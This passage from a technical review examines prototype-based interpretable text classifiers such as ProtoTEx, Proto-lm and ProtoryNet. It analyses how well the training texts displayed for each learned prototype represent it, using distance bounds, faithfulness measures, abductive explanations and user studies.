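The display can shade each word by its weight. The next layer inverts the distances so that close prototypes produce large values, and a positive weight again means support for a class. Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others.

ProtoTEx draws each text towards its nearest prototype. Proto-lm does something close to the reverse, with two penalties that depend on a chosen number K:

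L_coh = (1/K) Σ ‖S − pⱼ‖², over the K most distant prototypes of the text's own class

L_sep = −(1/K) Σ ‖S − pⱼ‖², over the K closest prototypes of other classes

The first penalty pulls in the stragglers of the right class, and the second pushes away the nearest prototypes of the wrong ones.

K has a large effect on how many prototypes share a displayed text. If a class has 500 prototypes and K is 500, every text pulls on all of them, and the first penalty is smallest when each prototype sits at the average of all the texts in the class. This penalty alone would put all 500 prototypes at one point and give them the same displayed text. With K = 1, each text pulls on only the furthest prototype. Xie and colleagues tested seven values of K on two sets of film reviews, with 1,000 prototypes in total, and counted a prototype as unique if no other had the same displayed text. The share of unique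 prototypes was highest at K = 1 and dropped sharply as K rose, while accuracy went up slightly. Tuning K for accuracy alone will therefore tend to give readers more repeated examples.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of prototypes up to about 1,000 and then levelled off. Xie and colleagues connect this with the encoder, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. The connection makes geometric sense because, in 1,024 dimensions, the distances to 1,025 points in general position determine where a vector lies, just as distances to three points not in a line do on a map. With about 1,000 prototypes, the similarities preserve nearly everything in the embedding, so the prototype layer hardly restricts what the classifier can use. A thousand prototypes are not always necessary, since ProtoTEx matched BART on one two-class task with only 20.

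If each displayed text has 15 words, reading the full set takes about an hour. An explanation that shows the five most similar prototypes covers half a percent of the set. A reader can check those five, but can no longer check the whole model. Being able to do so was the main advantage of a small set of prototypes over a kNN classifier's index.

Proto-lm is about as accurate as the model it is built on. With RoBERTa-large as the encoder, it scored 95.8% on IMDB, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary classifier. On a large dataset for natural language inference, it scored 90.1%, compared with 90.2%. The biggest gain was on a small inference dataset, where Proto-lm raised BERT-large's accuracy from 70.1% to 76.2%. Xie and colleagues took most of the comparison figures from earlier publications, so small differences may come from how each team trained its models.

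To label a prototype, Proto-lm searches only the training texts of that prototype's class. A positive prototype therefore never has a negative review as its label, but the restriction also hides mismatches that someone checking the model would want to see. For the remark "could easily be called the best korean film of 2002", the five labels include "utterly absorbing", "the film's intimate camera work" and "of masterpiece". The last is a fragment because the dataset contains phrases cut out of reviews as well as whole sentences.

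### Attention in place of distance

Two later models replace the distances with attention, in ways that give the prototypes very different roles.

*GAProtoNet* (Wen, Tan and Weber, 2024) passes only prototypes to the output layer. The model transforms the input's embedding and each prototype with learned matrices, then compares them to compute an attention score for each prototype. It drops the prototypes that score below a threshold and averages the rest, weighted by their scores. Four such units, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The input affects the answer only by determining which prototypes are used and how they are weighted, which is a strong reason to say that the prototypes produce the decision.

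GAProtoNet labels each prototype with the one training text whose embedding is most similar to it, but it measures this similarity before the attention heads' matrices transform the vectors. The attention scores depend on the transformed vectors, and each head transforms them differently. Two vectors that are close before the transformation can be far apart after it, so a head that relies heavily on a prototype might give a low score to the text displayed for it.

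Wen and colleagues compared GAProtoNet with ProtoTEx and with ordinary classifiers. The figures are accuracies.

| Dataset | ProtoTEx | GAProtoNet with DistilBERT | GAProtoNet with RoBERTa | RoBERTa-large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 95.9% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | 92.4% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Yelp | 93.1% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Tweets (4 classes) | 75.3% | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.6% |
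| Yahoo (10 classes) | 70.3% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 75.5% |

The GAProtoNet paper credits the attention mechanism for the model's lead over ProtoTEx. But when GAProtoNet uses the small encoder DistilBERT, it loses nearly all of that lead on IMDB and the tweets, though it keeps most of it on Yelp. GAProtoNet does clearly worse than RoBERTa-large only on the task with ten classes.

*ProtoSiTex* classifies texts that can have several labels at once, such as a hotel review that discusses the room, the food and the price. The program cuts each sentence at commas and semicolons and assigns every part to its closest prototype. Training alternates between adjusting the prototypes and adjusting the classifier, as in ProtoTEx, but each epoch has 10 rounds for the prototypes and 100 for the classifier. The number of prototypes ranges from 4 to 64.

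In this model, attention runs the other way, from each prototype to the parts of the review. The classifier receives a mixture of those parts, which the prototype determines but is not included in. A network of several layers then predicts labels for each prototype from its mixture, so the same prototype can stand for "Food" in one review and "Pricing & Value" in another, even though the displayed examples, which are the training fragments closest to the prototype, stay the same. The paper fairly calls the model "semi-interpretable" because of such hidden steps.

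Each part of a review gets the label scores of its prototype, and the program adds the scores for each label and caps the sum at 1. This is meant to work like a logical "or", but small scores accumulate. In a nine-sentence review, the average length in the dataset, a "Food" score of 0.06 from each sentence would add up to 0.54 even if no sentence were about food.

Other errors may come from how the program splits text into parts. One guest praised a "spacious room with balcony with amazing view of the valley and the falls". People labelled this as about both the room and the location, but the model found only the room. The paper attributes this to overlapping prototypes. A simpler explanation may be that the remark contains no comma, so the program treated it as a single part and assigned it to a single prototype.

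On 3,002 hotel reviews with eight possible labels, ProtoSiTex reached a macro-F1 of 87.2%, the same as RoBERTa-Large. The older prototype models scored between 62% and 77%, but this comparison is weak evidence about their designs. ProSeNet and ProtoLens have identical scores on all three measures, including a balanced accuracy of 50.00%, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer for every review. They evidently did not learn the task in this set-up. On the tweets, which have four classes, the Proto-lm run was right only 22% of the time. The figures for ProSeNet, ProtoryNet and ProtoTEx on IMDB and the tweets are identical to those of Wen and colleagues, so they are not a second measurement.

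### Between labelling and projection

ProtoLens compares each prototype with a few words of the input. It slides a window, ideally of five words, along the text and measures how similar each stretch is to the prototype. It then fits bell-shaped curves to these similarities to find where they peak, and keeps the words around the peak.

Its prototypes move towards groups of similar training sentences instead of staying where training puts them or landing on a training text. Wei and Zhu first cluster all the training sentences and keep the 50 closest to each cluster's centre as candidates. During training, the program repeatedly finds the three candidates most similar to a prototype and moves the prototype towards their average by at most a set step τ. With τ = 1, a prototype 3 units from the average ends up 2 units away, and one 0.5 units away lands almost exactly on it. The reader sees the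 three candidates, which together indicate what surrounds the prototype even if none is at its position. Seeing three sentences also makes it easier to recognise a quirk of any one of them.

Leaving out this alignment lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points on five datasets. Keeping the prototypes near real sentences therefore seems to have improved this model's accuracy. Between 20 and 50 prototypes worked best, depending on the dataset.

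The matches can still mislead. In a negative review of a disaster film, the words "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" matched a prototype with a similarity of 0.676. The prototype's weight is −0.809, so the match contributes about −0.55, nearly as much as a complaint about cheap special effects (−0.63). The sentences displayed for the prototype come from people who had to force themselves to keep watching, one of whom gave up halfway. The reviewer watched to the end and did not mention a struggle in the matched words.

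*A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection* (2025) still uses full projection, replacing each of its 20 prototypes per class with the embedding of the nearest training comment. To save time, the program searches only a random tenth of more than 120,000 comments. The closest comment has a one-in-ten chance of being in that sample, so most prototypes move further than necessary, and each move changes the classifier. The shortcut would do less harm in nearest-text labelling, because a poor label does not change the predictions.

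### Descriptions beside or instead of examples

Some recent systems have a language model write the label. ProtoSiTex passes the fragments closest to each prototype to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes a short summary of their common theme. A summary is quicker to read than a list of fragments, but it adds a second layer of interpretation, because the fragments are already an interpretation of the prototype.

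The prototype language models of Ley and colleagues offer another kind of evidence about a prototype, namely its effect. At each position, the model splits its internal state into a weighted sum of a few prototypes and a remainder r, and the scores for the next word are

W·r + Σᵢ aᵢ · (W·pᵢ)

where W is the output layer and aᵢ is how strongly prototype i is active. The product W·pᵢ is the same for every input and lists the words that the prototype makes more or less likely. A description based on it cannot be wrong about the direction of the effect, as the picture of a 2 was for the digit prototype of Li and colleagues. The remainder also affects the scores, and no prototype explains that part. ProtoTEx has nothing comparable, since its output layer receives only distances to prototypes.

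*MD-ProTector* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses eight prototypes for human writing and eight for machine-written text, and its detector classifies a text by comparing how close it is to the nearest prototype of each kind. The detector shows users no examples, but the paper describes for other researchers the groups of test texts closest to each prototype. In one machine group, 63% of the texts are Yelp reviews. In one human group, 84% of the texts use first-person words, but other human texts from the same sources use them just as often. Showing a single sentence carries the same risk, because it can show what texts near a prototype are like without showing how they differ from other texts.

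A prototype isn't always a learned vector. *HatePrototypes* (2025), for example, derives its class prototypes from as few as 50 examples per class without training any parameters. For the models that do learn their prototypes and show them to readers, these are the units each one displays and how it chooses them.

| Model | Displayed text | How the program chooses it | Does the prototype move onto it? |
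|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTEx | One training sentence | Closest to the prototype | No |
| Proto-lm | One training text, with words shaded by weight | Closest within the prototype's class | No |
| GAProtoNet | One training text | Most similar to the prototype | No |
| ProtoLens | Three training sentences, beside a span of the input | Most similar among preselected candidates | Towards their average |
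| Sarcasm model | One training comment | Closest in a random tenth of the training set | Yes |
| ProtoSiTex | Several fragments of training sentences and a written summary | Highest cosine similarity | No |

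## Does the displayed text stand for the learned prototype?

Das and colleagues' argument that ProtoTEx's explanations are "faithful by design" covers only the prototype vectors. Applying it to the training sentences that readers see also requires assuming that a sentence can stand in for its vector.

Xie and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for Proto-lm that bears on this premise. They describe each prototype as a soft cluster of training texts, in which text i has the probability

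πᵢ = η/dᵢ

where dᵢ is its distance from the prototype and η makes the probabilities add up to 1. A text that is twice as far away gets half the probability. One can define such probabilities for any point in the space, however, so they do not show that the cluster means anything. They also weaken the case for displaying a single text. If the nearest of 10,000 texts lies half as far from the prototype as all the others, its probability is 2/10,001, or about 0.02%. The formula gives one text all the weight only when its distance from the prototype is zero.

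### How far a label can mislead

Let g be the mapping gap between a prototype p and its displayed text s. No side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together, so for any input x,

d(x, s) ≤ d(x, p) + g and d(x, p) ≤ d(x, s) + g

and therefore

|d(x, s) − d(x, p)| ≤ g

The input's distance from the displayed text differs from the distance that the model used by at most the gap.

Suppose that on a number line the prototype is at 0, its displayed text at 0.6 and an input at −0.6. With ProSeNet's similarity function, the input has a similarity of exp(−0.36) ≈ 0.70 to the prototype but only exp(−1.44) ≈ 0.24 to the displayed text. If the prototype has a weight of 2.1, it adds 1.47 to the class total, while the displayed text in its place would add 0.50. A second input at 0.6, the same point as the displayed text, would also have a similarity of 0.70 to the prototype. The two inputs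 would therefore add the same amount to the class total, even though their similarities to the displayed text are 0.24 and 1.

The input at −0.6 is a worst case, because the prototype lies exactly between it and the text. In general,

d(x, s)² = d(x, p)² + g² − 2(x − p)·(s − p)

and the last term vanishes when the directions from the prototype to the input and to the text are perpendicular. The similarity to the displayed text is then exp(−0.72) ≈ 0.49. Two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this may be the more typical result, unless the embeddings vary along only a few directions.

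The gap between a prototype and its displayed text can also change which example looks most relevant. If one prototype is closer to the input than another by more than the sum of their gaps, its displayed text is closer too. Otherwise, the text at the top of the list may be less similar to the input than the text below it.

The gap's effect on the numbers depends on how the system uses distance. ProtoryNet's similarity falls so slowly with distance that the example on the line gives 0.94 and 0.89. But ProtoryNet passes on only the closest prototype, and a small shift can change which prototype is closest. ProtoTEx starts from squared distances, where a gap of g can produce a discrepancy of up to g(2d + g) for an input at distance d from the prototype. Before normalisation, a gap of 0.6 can therefore produce a discrepancy of up to 1.08 at a distance of 0.6 and up to 12.36 at a distance of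 10.

Systems that use cosine similarity need a different bound. One minus the cosine is not a true distance: two steps of 45° add up to 0.59, but a single step of 90° counts as 1. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, use a rule that comes from the angles themselves. If the prototype has a cosine of a with the input and b with the displayed text, the cosine between the input and the displayed text lies between

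ab − √(1 − a²)·√(1 − b²) and ab + √(1 − a²)·√(1 − b²)

If an input and the displayed text each have a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the prototype, their cosine similarity with each other is between 0.77 and 1. In the prototype language models of Ley and colleagues, the lowest average cosine similarity between the prototypes and their nearest real contexts was roughly 0.94, so even there the displayed text could be noticeably less similar to an input than the prototype is.

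Papers on text classifiers rarely report the gap between a prototype and its displayed text. Xie and colleagues compared it for three ways of training prototypes, on two datasets. The average normalised gap was about the same with Proto-lm's own training as with ProtoTEx's, and much smaller than with ProtoPNet's loss function. The comparison is unfair to ProtoPNet, the image classifier that introduced projection, because projection reduces its gap to zero regardless of the loss function. The average also doesn't show whether the gaps are small compared with the distances between inputs and prototypes. A gap of 0.6 matters much more when inputs are typically 1 away from prototypes than when they are 10 away.

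Repeated displayed texts can show that a gap exists without anyone measuring it. If two prototypes have the same displayed text, their gaps must add up to at least the distance between the two prototypes. Proto-lm often repeats displayed texts when training pulls many prototypes towards each text, so some of its prototypes must have a gap unless those that share a text have identical vectors.

### When each system closes the gap

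The finished classifier has no gap if projection was the last step that changed the encoder or the prototypes. In ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues project the prototypes, freeze them along with the encoder, and then train only the final layer's weights. The gap stays at zero, and the weights adapt to the prototypes' new positions.

ProSeNet projects every four epochs and then resumes training the whole model, which can reopen the gap between a prototype and the example displayed for it. Ming and colleagues trained their car-fault, heartbeat and protein models for 24, 36 and 40 epochs. These are all multiples of four, so training may have ended with a projection, but Ming and colleagues do not say whether it did.

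The description of ProtoryNet leaves unclear whether the displayed sentences replace the learned prototypes or only label them. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, an earlier version of the ProtoryNet paper, write that they project the prototypes every ten epochs, as ProSeNet and ProtoPNet do. But their formula returns a sentence, not a new vector, and their algorithm listing includes projection only at the end, after pruning and retraining, not in the main training loop. If that step only looks up sentences, it is nearest-text labelling, but if it also replaces the vectors, it changes the input to an LSTM that has already finished training. The step that computes the sentiment scores adds to the ambiguity because it equates each prototype with the embedding of its sentence but comes before the lookup. Anyone with a trained model could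 settle the question by embedding the displayed sentences, of which the Yelp model has only 15, and comparing the embeddings with the stored vectors.

| System | Does displayed text replace the vector? | What can change afterwards | Gap in the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (images) | Yes | Weights of the final layer | Zero |
| ProSeNet | Yes, every four epochs | Encoder and prototypes, until the next projection | Zero if training ends with a projection |
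| ProSeNet after a user's edits | Yes, at every step | Nothing that separates text and vector | Zero |
| ProtoryNet | Unclear | LSTM and output layers | Zero or unknown |
| ProtoTEx and Proto-lm | No | Not applicable | Whatever training leaves |

Xie and colleagues rely on labels because the methods that turn an image prototype back into part of a picture do not work on language embeddings. They consider interpreting text prototypes an open problem.

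### Would the displayed texts give the same answers?

Chen and colleagues' guarantee that projection preserves correct predictions holds only if the prototypes move little and the correct class has a wide lead. The constant δ limits how far each prototype may move, as a fraction of its distance from the input. With δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct class may move by up to 22% of its distance from the closest part of the image, and a prototype of another class by slightly less than 18%. Prototypes of the correct class must also start within 0.71 of the image. One that starts 0.5 away can move by up to 0.11, and one that matches the image exactly cannot move at all. The limit on movement is therefore strictest for the closest matches, which are the ones an explanation displays.

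At the first projection, ProtoPNet does not meet the theorem's assumption about weights, because each prototype has a weight of −0.5 for every class other than its own. The theorem also guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same, so the similarity scores and the order of the examples may still change.

A similar guarantee for ProSeNet follows from the steepest slope of its similarity function, 0.86. Class c stays ahead of class k if its lead is greater than

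0.86 · Σᵢ |w_cᵢ − w_kᵢ| · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gap of prototype i. Ming and colleagues' Yelp model has 80 prototypes with weights large enough to matter. If each of them had a weight of 1.5 for one class and a gap of 0.05, the required lead would be 5.2, which corresponds to a probability of 99.4%. This is a cautious bound, since in practice many of the shifts would cancel out.

Testing the classifier directly would be more informative. After training ProtoTEx or Proto-lm, one could replace every prototype with the embedding of its displayed text, run the test set again and count the changed predictions. If almost none changed, the displayed texts could replace the prototypes, which would be good support for the premise missing from the argument for faithfulness. If many changed, the displayed texts would be misleading labels, even though each is the closest text available. The test needs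 no further training, and replacing one prototype at a time could show how many predictions each replacement changes.

### What a zero gap leaves unexplained

When there is no gap between the learned prototype and the displayed text, readers see the text whose embedding the model used. They still don't know which properties of the text shaped that embedding, since an embedding can reflect a review's subject, tone, length and punctuation all at once.

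Hong and colleagues used an explanation from ProSeNet in their survey that shows the difficulty. A customer complains that a car had more problems after an $800 repair, and ProSeNet wrongly labels the review positive. These are the three prototypes in the explanation:

| Displayed review | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A supermarket with good service and well-stocked shelves | 0.732 | 0.784 towards "positive" |
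| A tiny Starbucks with friendly, fast staff | 0.718 | 0.445 towards "negative" |
| "Exceeded my expectations!", followed by praise for fried chicken and yams | 0.715 | 0.751 towards "negative" |

The last review is plainly favourable, yet it counts as evidence for "negative". Perhaps most of the training reviews near it were complaints, or the encoder responded to the word "not" in "not greasy" and "not overbearing". ProSeNet also ignores class labels when it projects, so a prototype that had learned to detect complaints could have been projected onto a compliment. The displayed text is consistent with all three explanations. Ming and colleagues print several neighbouring reviews beside some of their prototypes, which would help to distinguish between these explanations. For example, if the neighbours all contained "not" but had no complaint in common, the wording would be the more likely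 cause.

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in ProtoPNet. Projection had removed the mapping gap, so the results concern which patches the encoder represents as similar. They argue that people can interpret such a network only if it rates two image patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested both directions of this claim on bird photographs, using three encoders.

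In the first experiment, they started with correctly classified photographs in which the network had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as one bird's head to another's. They then searched for small pixel changes that would move the match elsewhere. Each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for people to notice. After 40 steps, the network matched the head prototype to a bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than before. It still predicted the right species, so the label did not reveal the wrong match.

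In the second experiment, which needed no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random. They then showed the network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs from these species. The two versions look almost alike to people, but without compression, similarity to the strongest prototype dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The network had learned to use the compression marks, although a person looking at its explanations would see only birds.

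The first experiment only partly applies to text. Any change to a word is visible, although a misspelling or a synonym may be hard to notice. A prototype for a whole document also has no location that could shift wrongly, but a model such as ProtoLens, which matches spans of words, could select an irrelevant span.

The second experiment has a closer counterpart in text classification. Suppose that most of the negative training reviews come from one website, which uses a different apostrophe character from the other sources. The encoder could learn to group reviews by that character. A displayed review would contain the character, but readers would notice the complaint instead and think it explained the match. A developer could check for this by swapping the character in some test reviews and seeing whether their similarities to the prototypes change.

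Hoffmann and colleagues list ProSeNet among the methods their argument concerns, but they experimented only on images. They present the results as a reason for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are often useful. Training on deliberately altered images made the explanations more robust but somewhat reduced accuracy.

### Removing prototypes from the calculation

Xie and colleagues tested the faithfulness of Proto-lm with two measures other researchers had developed for explanations that highlight words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output after removing the parts the explanation marks as important. Sufficiency is the drop when only those parts remain. A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency.

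For prototypes, the program selects the k% that are most similar to the input. It removes a prototype by setting its weights to zero. If z is the total for the predicted class and S is the selected set, then

Comprehensiveness = (z − z_without S) / z

Sufficiency = (z − z_only S) / z

Xie and colleagues averaged their results over four datasets, with k at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. As k grew, comprehensiveness generally rose and the sufficiency score generally fell. The output changed relatively little when they removed the least similar prototypes, and a lot when they kept only those. They take these trends as evidence that the explanations are faithful.

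Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are not independent measures for Proto-lm, because its class total is a plain sum of contributions, one per prototype. Suppose the total is 4 and the selected prototypes contribute 1. Without them the total is 3, so comprehensiveness is 0.25. With only them it is 1, so the sufficiency score is 0.75. The two scores always add up to 1, and both measure the selected prototypes' share of the total. That share is useful to know because the most similar prototypes need not have the largest weights, but the two scores amount to a single finding. In a model with 1,000 prototypes, even the smallest setting removes ten, twice as many as Proto-lm's explanations show.

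The measures also use the total for only one class, while the prediction depends on the differences between classes. If removing some prototypes lowered every class's total by 1, comprehensiveness in the example above would be 0.25, but the probabilities would stay the same.

A more basic limitation is that neither formula involves the displayed text. Shuffling the texts so that every prototype had the wrong one would leave both scores unchanged. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the vectors matter to the model, which was never much in doubt, but does not test whether the texts describe them.

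### How many comparisons guarantee a prediction

Even accurate labels can mislead if too few are shown. In the car-repair example, the supermarket review adds 0.732 × 0.784 ≈ 0.57 to "positive", and the other two add 0.32 and 0.54 to "negative". The displayed evidence favours "negative" by 0.28, but ProSeNet predicted "positive". Unless the printed numbers contain a mistake, prototypes that the reader cannot see changed the result.

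In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation must include to guarantee the prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input that guarantees the same prediction for every input that shares them. Earlier methods used facts about single pixels, which are hard for people to interpret and slow for computers to check. Abductive latent explanations instead use comparisons between the input's embedding and the prototypes.

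Their example is an invented classifier with five prototypes for two species of penguin.

| Prototype | Activation in the photograph | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. An explanation that shows only the strongest prototype attributes the answer to the royal beak. But a second photograph could have the same activation of 8 for the royal beak, with 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch. The totals would then be 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the classifier would answer "emperor", but the explanation would still show the royal beak.

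Adding the neck patch is enough to rule this out. If the explanation lists the two strongest prototypes, with activations of 8 and 3, every other activation must lie between 0 and 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor beak and the black back have activations of 3 and the royal crest has an activation of 0. The emperor total is then 81 and the royal total is 95, so the answer is certain to be "royal". The reader needs the second prototype, which is evidence for the wrong species, because it limits how much evidence for that species there can be, and a display of only supporting examples would omit it.

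The simplest of three methods lists prototypes in order of strength until the answer is certain. The other two use geometry to get tighter limits. The distances between prototypes are known in advance, so measuring the input's distance to one prototype also limits its distance to all the others, by the same triangle inequality that bounds the mapping gap. Two measured distances confine the input to a sphere that is often much smaller than one distance alone would give. For example, an input that is 1 away from each of two prototypes 1.6 apart is exactly 0.6 from their midpoint. The program adds comparisons until the limits guarantee the answer, then removes any that are unnecessary.

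Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average size of the explanations for four of these datasets. For the birds and cars, the program divides each image into 49 parts, and the last two columns count pairs of a part and a prototype.

| Dataset | Strongest prototypes needed, correct predictions | Same, wrong predictions | Comparisons with the triangle inequality, correct predictions | Same, wrong predictions |
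|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 8.8 | none sampled | 6.2 | none sampled |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

They conclude that nearly all explanations in ProtoPNet's usual style, with ten or so prototypes, are misleading, because the average number of prototypes needed to guarantee a prediction is above ten on every dataset except the digits. But an average can't show that this is true of nearly all explanations. For correctly classified cars the average is 12.3, which a few very long explanations could produce even if most cars needed fewer than ten prototypes. The result for birds is more convincing, since an average of 217 is hard to reconcile with ten being enough for most images. Even so, an explanation that fails to guarantee its prediction is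 incomplete rather than false, and whether this harms readers depends on how often real inputs resemble the worst case.

Wrong predictions needed longer explanations throughout, and for birds they needed all 98,000 possible comparisons. Soria and colleagues suggest that an explanation's length could serve as a warning of uncertainty. Wrong predictions probably need longer explanations because they tend to win by narrow margins, which require tighter limits, so the model's ordinary confidence might provide much the same warning with less computation.

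The original method covered only Euclidean distance. The 2026 extension by Soria and colleagues adds cosine similarity, prototypes that are probability distributions instead of points, and models that compare only some dimensions. The method that lists the strongest prototypes works with any similarity measure with a known minimum. Both papers test image classifiers, but the reasoning applies to any model in which a linear layer turns the similarities into class totals. That includes ProSeNet and Proto-lm but not ProtoryNet, whose LSTM is not linear. CIFAR-10 is the closest parallel to a text classifier with one embedding per document, because the network there reduces each image to a single vector. Over all predictions on that dataset, using the triangle inequality cut the average explanation from 41.4 comparisons to 8.7.

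For the pizza review, ProSeNet's two displayed prototypes add 1.78 to "negative", and no other prototype can have a similarity above 0.30. Ming and colleagues print four favourable prototypes with weights of 1.58, 1.23, 2.82 and 2.28. If all four had a similarity of 0.30, they would add 2.37 to "positive", which is more than 1.78, so the two displayed examples do not guarantee a "negative" answer.

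Now suppose that these four are the only favourable prototypes and that each is 2 away from "good food but worst service". The review's similarity of 0.69 to that prototype puts it 0.61 away, so it is at least 1.39 from each favourable one. Its similarity to each of them is then at most 0.14, and together they add at most 1.14. The first displayed prototype alone adds 1.45 to "negative", so this one comparison guarantees that the answer is "negative".

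That guarantee depends on the distance to the prototype's vector. If the reader knows only that the review is 0.61 away from the displayed text, and the mapping gap is 0.3, the prototype itself could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.91 away. The favourable prototypes could then have similarities of up to 0.30 and add 2.41, while the first displayed prototype might add as little as 0.92, so the comparison no longer guarantees anything.

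## What user studies of learned prototypes measured

Testing whether a prototype's displayed text helps readers requires a user study, although a program can measure how far the text lies from the prototype. Researchers have run such studies on ProSeNet, ProtoryNet, ProtoTEx and Proto-lm, and Hase and Bansal ran one on a prototype model they built for the purpose. The results are hard to compare because participants' tasks differed between studies.

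| Study | What participants had to do | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet (2019) | Pick the displayed text most like a review | The most popular choice |
| ProtoryNet (2023) | Pick the displayed text most like a given text | The model's choice |
| ProtoryNet (2023) | Find the match that misled the model | The researchers' choice |
| ProtoTEx (2022) | Say whether a sentence is propaganda | The dataset's label |
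| ProtoTEx (2022) and Proto-lm (2023) | Predict the model's answer for the text being explained | The model's answer |
| Hase and Bansal (2020) | Predict the model's answer for new or altered inputs | The model's answer |

### Do people see the resemblance?

Ming and colleagues recruited people with no expertise in machine learning on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each question, participants read a restaurant review and the displayed texts of three prototypes, then chose the text with the sentiment most similar to the review's, or "None of the above". One text belonged to the prototype that ProSeNet rated closest to the review, and the other two to randomly chosen prototypes. This comes close to testing the condition that Hoffmann and colleagues set for image prototypes, that a model should rate two things as similar exactly when a person would.

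Ming and colleagues divided 70 questions among four questionnaires and collected 20 responses to each. After removing responses that failed quality checks, they had an average of 12.5 per question. They treated the most popular option as correct and excluded questions on which "None of the above" won. ProSeNet's choice was correct on 61.8% of the remaining questions, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of three texts at random.

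How good a score of 61.8% is depends on how easy the wrong options were to rule out. In the question that the paper prints, the review praises the food and service and recommends the mushrooms, and all three options are enthusiastic remarks about food, so two careful readers could easily disagree about the answer. In other questions, the random options may have been complaints, which anyone could rule out if the review was favourable.

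The participants agreed with the majority 66.7% of the time, so ProSeNet did almost as well as a typical person. However, Ming and colleagues had excluded everyone who agreed with the majority less than half the time. Some of these people were probably careless, but others may have seen different resemblances, and their disagreement was relevant to the question. According to the paper, Ming and colleagues had already used the votes to set the correct answers before excluding anyone, so the exclusion raised the participants' score but not the model's. If anything, this makes ProSeNet look worse by comparison. It also makes people seem to agree about similarity more than they did.

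Ming and colleagues then used the results to edit the model. For each question that ProSeNet got wrong, they looked at the prototype it had chosen and the reviews nearest to that prototype. If those reviews did not share a sentiment, they deleted the prototype. If the reviews agreed but the displayed text represented them badly, they replaced it with one of the reviews. They revised 13 of the 80 prototypes and removed five. In a second round of the survey, ProSeNet's score rose to 68.2% and the participants' to 69.8%.

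The paper calls the model's gain significant, but 6.4 percentage points on at most 70 questions is only four or five questions. If the two rounds used different questions, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so chance could easily have produced the gain. If they used the same questions, some improvement would be expected, because the edits addressed the questions that ProSeNet had got wrong. The firmer result is that the many edits barely changed the classifier's accuracy, which rose by 0.1%.

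Hong and colleagues used the same kind of question to compare ProtoryNet with ProSeNet. They surveyed 111 people, 42 of whom described themselves as non-technical. The technical participants came from the researchers' own university, held at least a master's degree and knew recurrent networks well. Participants answered ten questions for each system, each offering one matched prototype, two random ones and "None of the above". Both groups picked the model's match significantly more often for ProtoryNet, and they generally rated its questions as easier on a scale from 1 to 5. Technical knowledge made no significant difference to the matching scores, which suggests that people can see what a text has in common with a network's examples without knowing how the network works.

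The comparison favours ProtoryNet because its prototypes are single sentences, while ProSeNet's are whole reviews. Two sentences are easier to compare than two reviews, whichever model paired them. It's fair to count short prototypes as an advantage, but the survey doesn't show that ProtoryNet's measure of similarity is closer to people's. Testing that would require a version of ProSeNet trained on single sentences.

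In the last task, each participant learned how one of the two systems works, then saw three of its wrong predictions and identified the prototype that caused each error. Most participants gave the answers that Hong and colleagues had agreed on beforehand. People did better with ProtoryNet, although the difference was significant only for the technical group. Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage to ProtoryNet's shorter prototypes.

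One of the questions used the complaint about an $800 car repair, which both systems labelled positive. ProSeNet's explanation, with its three favourable reviews, runs to about 110 words. ProtoryNet's has about 26:

| Sentence in the complaint | Displayed text | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't go." | Someone won't return to this location (paraphrased) | 0.005 |
| More problems after the repair (paraphrased) | A business that gets too many complaint letters (paraphrased) | 0.198 |
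| "Unbelievable!" | "but eh" | 0.683 |

Only one of the three scores is above 0.5, so a participant could find the prototype responsible without reading any of the texts. ProSeNet's explanation also has only one prototype out of three that counts towards "positive", but participants had to work this out from similarities, weights and labels. The task therefore tested both how easy the numbers were to read and how well people understood the examples.

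The lessons before the task also differed in difficulty. People assigned to ProSeNet learned to multiply each similarity by its weight and add up the results, as in 0.86 × 1.58 + 0.68 × 1.23 + 0.50 × 2.82 ≈ 3.61. People assigned to ProtoryNet were taught that the model follows the rise and fall of the sentiment scores. This explanation is easier to grasp but less accurate, since ProtoryNet's LSTM never receives those scores. A person could do well on the task while misunderstanding how the model works.

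### Do people do the task better?

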